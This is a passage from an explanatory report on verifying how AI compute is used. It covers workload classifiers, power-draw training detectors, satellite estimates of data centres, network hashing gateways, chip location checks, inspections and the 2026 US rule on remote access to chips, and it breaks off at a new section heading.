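In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs were training runs. A far smaller share of its alarms would be correct on a cloud where one job in a thousand was the kind an investigator wanted.

The last row shows the result if the provider first excludes all but the 200 largest jobs and all ten real cases are among those 200. Heim and colleagues recommend filtering by size because only a few customers have enough chips to train an advanced model. However, a developer can avoid the filter by splitting the job.

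Long jobs create more opportunities for error. Rahman and Tajdari's main results are for 30-second windows, and a 30-day job has 86,400 of those on each chip. If 3.06% of windows produced a false alarm, an innocent job of that length would trigger about 2,600 per chip. A provider would have to combine many windows before reaching a conclusion, without averaging away a short burst of hidden training. Discussing earlier tests, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) similarly argues that only continuous recordings show how well a detector works as a monitor.

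Researchers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given what could happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one, and think the burden would be modest because few companies can afford to train frontier models.

Their thresholds might affect more companies than that suggests. They would set the rate threshold so low that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train below it. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a period of three years, the rate threshold would be about 270 H100s at 40% utilisation. A cluster of that size costs around $540,000 a month at $2.74 per GPU per hour, which many companies with no interest in frontier models could afford.

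The provider can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more training. Either way, if the odds are like those in the first two rows of the table, an alarm justifies asking the customer for an explanation but not shutting down its job.

### Customers' privacy

Through compute accounting and classification, a cloud provider can use records it already holds to learn who rented the chips, when, how much computing the chips could have done and probably whether the customer was training a model, but not what the model was for, what data went into it or whether it is dangerous. Customers may object that these methods amount to surveillance of their business, but the methods do not require anyone to read code, training data or users' messages.

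The totals are still commercially sensitive. Rivals would like to know that a developer had just finished a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and some cloud companies, such as Google, compete with their own customers in AI. Replacing names with identifiers gives limited protection, because so few customers rent 16,000 accelerators that competitors could often guess which one it was. Having a regulator or an independent body combine the records would therefore be safer than using a platform open to all providers. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

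More detailed readings carry more risk. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their nine readings protect privacy because they record only physical effects, such as heat and power. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of a model, and even users' text. Readings taken once a second contain much less detail than the millions per second an external probe can capture. A provider could reduce the risk further by keeping only the classifier's result.

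Some rules would depend on facts that these records cannot show, such as whether a developer used a forbidden dataset or carried out a safety test. Confidential computing might help. It runs code in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which hides the code and data from the provider. The chip can also issue a cryptographic statement about what ran there. A customer could use this to prove that it ran a particular test and got a particular score, without revealing the model.

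The H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD have this feature, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to give sensitive data to the verifier. The proofs would also cover only the jobs a customer chose to disclose, so a provider would still need its records of accelerator-hours to detect any undisclosed jobs.

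## Checking a data centre without trusting its operator

When a compute provider is the suspect, an inspector needs evidence from sources other than the provider. The inspector can get some of it off-site, from satellite images and building permits. The rest comes from meters on the power supply, devices on the network links, signal travel times and visits to the server room.

### Satellite images and permits

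Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the large machines that remove it usually stand beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives this as a key reason outsiders can find big sites.

Epoch AI gets many of its first leads from news reports, company announcements and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories.

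The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

Analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and width of its fans, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They also allow for overhead, such as heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

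Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, plus the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment, 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 70,000 H100s. When analysts do not know which chips a site has, they infer the type from its opening date, as Cottier and Bye did for Horinger.

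Permits provide a second estimate of a site's peak power demand. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often size them to cover the site's peak demand, although this is a less reliable guide at the largest AI sites. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources that put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

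Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably understates the model's error, because the analysts had tuned the model using the same comparisons. The earlier factor of 1.4 is a more cautious margin of error, and would put the 100-megawatt site at between 50,000 and 98,000 H100s.

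Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also criticises Epoch AI's published method for not explaining in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

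Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site does not exist.

Even a perfect estimate of capacity would not show what the chips were doing or for whom. Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A cooling tower also looks the same in an image during training and inference. Satellite images are most useful for finding an undeclared site or checking the declared size of a known one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

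Governments could instead track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Distributed training may let many modest sites work together as one large data centre, and the supply chain for advanced chips passes through only a few companies.

### The rhythm of training in the power supply

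A power meter on the cable that feeds a data centre can help distinguish training from inference. In each step of a large training run, the accelerators run the model forwards and backwards at high power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange corrections. Because they work in lockstep, the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this regular pattern because users' requests keep joining and leaving the queue and the work changes from moment to moment.

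*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because one overheating GPU or congested link can slow the entire run for seconds to hours. A test for a single fixed frequency soon loses the signal.

Their detector uses a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers adapted to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then picks one frequency per frame, choosing the path through the frames with the highest score:

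score = average over all frames of (contrast − frequency steps moved since the last frame).

Contrast is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency relative to the median strength in that frame. Training produces a strong line that the path can follow even when the line bends. Inference produces scattered peaks, and each jump between them lowers the path's score. The detector reports training if the score passes a threshold that only 1% of simulated traces without a large training run reach.

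When the operator did not try to hide its runs, the detector found all of those with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter can be fairly basic, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging each reading over a full second largely cancels out the rise and fall, and detection drops to 32%.

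Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight general ways to disguise training, at a total of 46 settings. The detector still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise made the training schedule highly irregular and hid 73% of five-minute windows.

But a large training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can combine many windows. Of 200 simulated runs with the strongest disguise, the combined test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would have missed nearly all the others, however long it continued.

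The combined test is also more practical for an honest operator. It produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, whereas a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce nearly three a day.

The disguise made learning less efficient, though it did not slow the chips. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for the earlier example of 16,000 H100s rented for a month, the job would take 22 million accelerator-hours instead of 11.5 million and, at $2.74 an hour, cost $61 million instead of $32 million. Frontier models are far larger than the test model, so the increase for them could be quite different.

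All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power and have not checked it against real traces. On a single A100, the rhythm changed power draw by only about 0.4%. The large swings in the simulation depend on many chips pausing together. Nobody has tested the detector on a real multi-GPU facility with an external meter.

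An alarm would also show only that the site's power use had a regular rhythm, which large batches of inference or a chip's own power controls can produce. A battery installed to smooth demand on the electricity grid could flatten the rhythm before it reached the meter. The inspector would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

### Probes on individual chips

Sensors closer to the chips can capture much more detail. In the H200 experiment mentioned earlier, Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second from a current probe around the chip's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

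Three of the four disguises tested barely affected the improved classifier, which still caught at least 99% of training. When the classifier had not been trained on examples of the fourth disguise, it caught only 48–88% of the training hidden that way. An extra rule based on the power dip at each optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor for which the inspector records only the permitted work, and which flags anything that looks different. In a test with a small model on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

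That is impressive for one chip, but a cluster of 16,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 1,800 alarms an hour.

The approach also depends on a good reference recording. If the recording includes training, the monitor may miss hidden training. An inspector can check the monitor by running a known training job, but this does not expose every faulty recording. The fault is easier to notice when the recording omits a permitted kind of work, because the monitor then raises constant alarms.

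### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Legal thresholds usually concern the amount of computing, which is harder to work out from electricity than the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relationship

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter gives only the total. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an honest operator might use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy on a declared job. If the operator does the job with 80, it can spend the other 20 on hidden work and the total will still look normal. The most that could be hidden is therefore

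(declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation,

provided the hidden work also fits into the time that the declared job leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the hidden work could amount to 1.16 times the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format, such as 8-bit arithmetic. This upper bound is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 0.41 times the same capacity.

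The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example could do 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a month at full speed. The consequences below assume that the A100 results carry over to them.

| Case | Hidden share of full capacity | Hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.16 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Schedule that matches the expected energy | 0.41 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Tightest extra checks and restrictions | 0.059 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

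The first two amounts are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To reach the third, the inspector needs much more than a power meter, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the conditions observed at the site. A meter alone is therefore better suited to detecting a training run than to measuring its size.

### Recording network traffic

Baker and colleagues divide verification at a known data centre into checking that declared jobs are what the operator claims and checking that no undeclared jobs ran. Network taps could help with both. In one version, trusted devices would intercept the data that accelerators exchange and compare it with the declared job. The strongest forms would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

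In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. Their design uses hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing the data will almost certainly change the hash, so an inspector who holds the hash can later confirm that the operator has produced the original data, without having kept a copy.

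All traffic would pass through a gateway, ideally after the data centre has removed the encryption used on the internet. The gateway would first rewrite packet headers and adjust their timing, since either could carry a hidden message. Some header fields must be unpredictable for security, so the operator and the inspector would generate random values for them together.

The gateway then hashes the contents of each packet and sends the hash to the inspector, and both sides record the time. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator its own copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no business secrets are leaving with the hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

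The operator keeps the original data. Months later, the inspector can pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a secure computing facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes, reruns the declared jobs and compares the results with what left the data centre. The inspector learns whether each job passed but does not see the data.

The inspector needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one is

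1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. This chance does not depend on the total volume of traffic, but it falls to 27% if the operator misreported only 0.01% of its records. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, 0.01% of a year's traffic would be about 612,000 requests.

Storing text looks manageable. The requests on that platform contain about 150 terabytes of text a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that streaming adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each output token, which would bring the total to roughly 650 terabytes. Images and video would need far more storage.

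The gateway would make the results of a secret training run hard to use, though it would not stop the run or detect it while it was under way. If the operator exported the finished model, the transfer would leave hashes that the operator would later have to explain. If the operator used the secret model to answer customers from the same building, the answers would not match the declared model's when the secure facility reran the requests.

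This works only if every connection passes through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else monitors the building for hidden transmitters and other ways to get data out. They also leave rerunning jobs to other researchers, which is a significant gap because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt on different runs. An honest operator might therefore fail an exact comparison, while a looser comparison could leave room for hidden data.

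The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that operators could evade network taps and power sensors until much more research and testing has been done. They recommend combining these devices with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology.

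### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export controls often depend on where a chip is, and an inspector can test this remotely by timing a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the signature proves which chip replied. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because light in fibre can cover at most 2,000 kilometres in that time.

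A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a signal even from the next building. For example, Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds would rule out Hong Kong, while one that took 40 milliseconds could have come from either city.

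The area within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the inspector would need shorter delays, or servers in several places, to tell neighbouring countries apart. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

They report that developers have built a basic prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same analysis for a much lower total, under $1 million over several years. Either amount is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

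The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Operators could also interfere with the network path or take over one of the servers. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's secret key the main security problem, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as "High" and its intrusiveness as "Not Invasive". The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But a chip's location doesn't show how it is used, since the chip can stay in an approved country while a customer elsewhere rents it over the internet.

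### Inspecting the machines

An inspector with a legal right to enter can look at the machines directly. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first supplies its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspectors then count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and photograph what they find. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as "Established" and its effectiveness as "High", but it is invasive, slow and expensive.

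Inspectors also need a reliable list to check against. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these record shipments over time, not what each site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centres with a special approval called Validated End User status must keep them and report twice a year.

A recent criminal case shows how someone might deceive an inspector. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. At least $510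 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

According to the indictment, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers that had already left. They allegedly showed the replicas to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, then relabelled some for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

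One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that another, Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges. The third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

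Remote methods would have been little help in those warehouses, because genuine servers in storage would also have been switched off, drawing no power and unable to respond to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who accompanies them, examine labels for tampering and test whether equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors could switch on a random sample of servers and use each chip's secret key to verify its identity. If a tenth of the servers were fake, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

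Video inspections would be cheaper than visits in person. Fixed cameras could watch the racks, or employees could carry a camera through the building under an inspector's direction. AI can now generate convincing live video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors make the footage harder to fake by giving unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They rate the effectiveness of video inspection as "Medium", below that of a visit in person.

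BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office for inspection. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so removing a few more should cause little disruption. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

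Visits and returns both start from chips or sites that the authorities already know. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq in the late 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to discover a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because it relied on inspecting known facilities. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

### On-chip metering and the readiness ranking

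A chip that reliably counted its own operations would remove much of the guesswork in estimating compute. Samar Ansari compares three designs for such a meter in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

The cheapest way to check a data centre would be to adapt the existing counters in Nvidia's H100 chips. This would suit a country regulating cooperative companies, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a dishonest operator.

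Another design would place thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use and can be renewed only with authorisation. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker could not defeat the design by disabling a single part, but the circuits would lie exposed across the chip's surface. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

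The third design would put a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and have it monitor all instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much this design would slow the chip.

Ansari's wider ranking covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. These are the ratings for most of the monitoring and verification mechanisms:

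| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, workload classification with cooperative providers, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, location by signal delay, workload classification that resists evasion |
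| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

The ranking has no separate entries for satellite tracking of data centres or for a gateway that hashes traffic. It is also slightly out of date. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The October simulations provide some, though not for a real building.

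A method that is ready to use may still be open to cheating. Physical inspection is in the top row, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly used replicas and stickers to prepare for one. On-chip metering is in the third row, although a treaty between rival states would probably need something like it. Ansari argues that such a treaty should require tampering to be detectable rather than impossible. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat the security on a few chips, but would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving traces that inspectors could find.

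Development time may be a greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to insist on a meter in every chip.

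## Laws that make cloud providers identify their customers

Bills and meters can show how much computing a customer used, but the account name is often whatever the customer typed in. A government can require cloud providers to check identities, as it does with banks. It can also forbid providers to supply certain customers without a licence, which forces providers to find out who their customers are. The United States proposed requiring identity checks in 2024 but has not finalised the requirement. In November 2026 it introduced a licence requirement aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

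### The model from banking

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it says it will do. When a company opens a bank account, the bank asks for proof of identity and the names of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It also asks what the account is for, so it can notice payments that do not fit that purpose, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

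Egan and Heim applied this model to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). If the developer in the earlier example wanted to rent 16,000 H100s, the provider would check the developer's registration papers, trace its shareholders to named people and record what it planned to train. Because the order would exceed a set compute threshold, the provider would keep detailed records and report the customer to the government if it appeared to be high-risk. A student who rented one GPU for a weekend would be far below the threshold.

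Egan and Heim want the threshold to cover the most advanced models while sparing other developers, so the government would have to keep revising it. They also see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can decide how much computing each customer gets and suspend access at any time, while a chip is hard to recover once exported.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because a payment between two banks leaves a record at both, which makes it easier to trace than a training run split between two clouds.

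### The proposed rule of 2024

Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud companies report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the order used the two thresholds described earlier. It built on a January 2021 order that called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers.

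Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone with at least 25% of the company. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity check had no compute threshold, so providers would have had to establish whether each customer, however small, was foreign. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run their own identity checks.

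The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its instruction to report training runs. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finalise the rule requiring identity checks.

### The licence requirement of November 2026

BIS advised in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

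The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Following a recent executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where older rules used "artificial intelligence", but the new term does not imply greater ability.

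BIS still regulates the chips, not remote access to them. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips or servers are for use in a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies to exporting the chips or servers, sending them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

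The rule covers only foreign data centres, because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. It applies even to foreign-made servers if they contain controlled American chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that sellers cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

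"Knowledge" has a broad meaning in American export law. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that ships 5,000 accelerators to a new data centre and takes care not to ask about its tenants could therefore break the rule. But if a tenant deceives a seller that made honest and thorough checks, the seller would have a good argument that it lacked knowledge.

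The nationality test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, have their headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. A company with Chinese shareholders but a genuine head office in Singapore, and no parent above it, seems to fall outside the licence requirement. BIS still expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, much as a bank does.

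### Converting the limit into chips

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed on which US export controls set their limits. BIS introduced TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip,

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is about twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is almost the same. The limit is therefore

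12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s,

or just under 95 servers of eight chips.

The limit is lower for newer chips. BIS calculates TPP using whichever number format gives the highest result, which for the B300 is 4-bit. At roughly 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, which puts the limit at a little over 200 chips. Its 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s would give a TPP of 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips.

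At $2.74 per accelerator-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $1.5 million a month. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a run the size of Marin's in about three months and reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year. Grok 4's training run would take them more than 50 years. The limit lets Chinese companies rent enough chips abroad for serious research, but not nearly enough at any one site for a frontier training run.

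TPP is also easier to check than a limit on total operations, because it does not depend on utilisation.

The rule's preamble leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together, because BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If the limit applied to each customer, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence. If it applied to the total, the second of those contracts would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS should add up the chips.

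### Linked sites, recommender systems and changes of use

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Unlike Order 14110, the new rule therefore counts two linked sites with 500 H100s each as having 1,000.

The rule is less effective against a customer that spreads its work over unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of five providers, giving it 3,750 in total. Each rental would be below the limit, so none of the five would need a licence unless the sites count as linked. Seferis and Fist propose a central body that could add up such rentals, but no such body exists.

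BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not think they pose the same threat. These systems run on the same accelerators as language models, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Published tests of the classifiers described earlier do not show that they could tell a recommender system from a language model. A provider may have to rely on the customer's declaration, backed by a contract and perhaps an audit.

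A chip may need a licence years after it leaves the United States, because American export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip never moves. If a data centre bought its accelerators for local hospitals and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply for a licence. This applies whether or not the Chinese company took part in the original sale.

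Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, losing access to new American hardware could be worse than losing one tenant.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed.

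### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imported 4,000 H100s for local customers and keeps them at a data centre in Johor. In January 2027, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company asks to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model.

The operator first traces the customer's ownership and finds that the ultimate parent is in China. It then multiplies 1,000 by 15,824 and gets 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit. The work is not a recommender system. Renting out the chips would therefore change their use, and the operator needs a licence before it begins. Small changes to the facts can alter the answer:

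| Change to the example | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The customer rents 750 H100s | No remote-access licence if it is the only Chinese customer, because the total is 11.9 million TPP |
| It rents 500 in Johor and 500 at a linked site in Singapore | Licence needed, because the two sites count together |
| It only recommends products in an online shop | No remote-access licence |
| The service began in October 2026 | The operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence |
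| A Thai reseller signs the contract | Licence needed if the operator knows, or deliberately avoids learning, who will use the chips |
| The operator belongs to an American company | Licence still needed for this customer, although new chips for the site may escape the separate Malaysian requirement |
| The subsidiary buys the chips itself | Licence needed under older rules |
| The data centre is in Ohio | No licence under this rule |

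Real contracts have been much larger than the limit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. At 36,000 TPP each, those chips would total about seven times the limit.

The Ohio case is also realistic. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that data centres in the United States supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance accounted for most of that share, and the centre expected it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, but even the lowest figure is about 30 times the limit abroad. Some of the capacity may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance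 has a minority stake, rather than Chinese AI development.

### Whether the earlier rentals were lawful

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. He has a commercial interest in that view, but it has other support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the Malaysian data centres, argues that the US government chose most of this system, and for good reasons. The advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014 is stronger evidence, because companies could reasonably rely on it.

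That advice best protects an independent data centre that bought its own chips and rented them out. It offers much less protection if the real buyer was a Chinese company's subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reports BIS guidance that chips for Chinese companies and their subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States have needed a licence since November 2023. An operator would be harder to classify if it ordered a building's worth of chips for one Chinese tenant and rented them all to that tenant for years.

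The new rule also contains statements about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" and advises operators to consider their enforcement risk. Until BIS brings a case or clarifies its position, a data centre operator could comply fully from now on and still be unsure about its older contracts.

### Customers' customers

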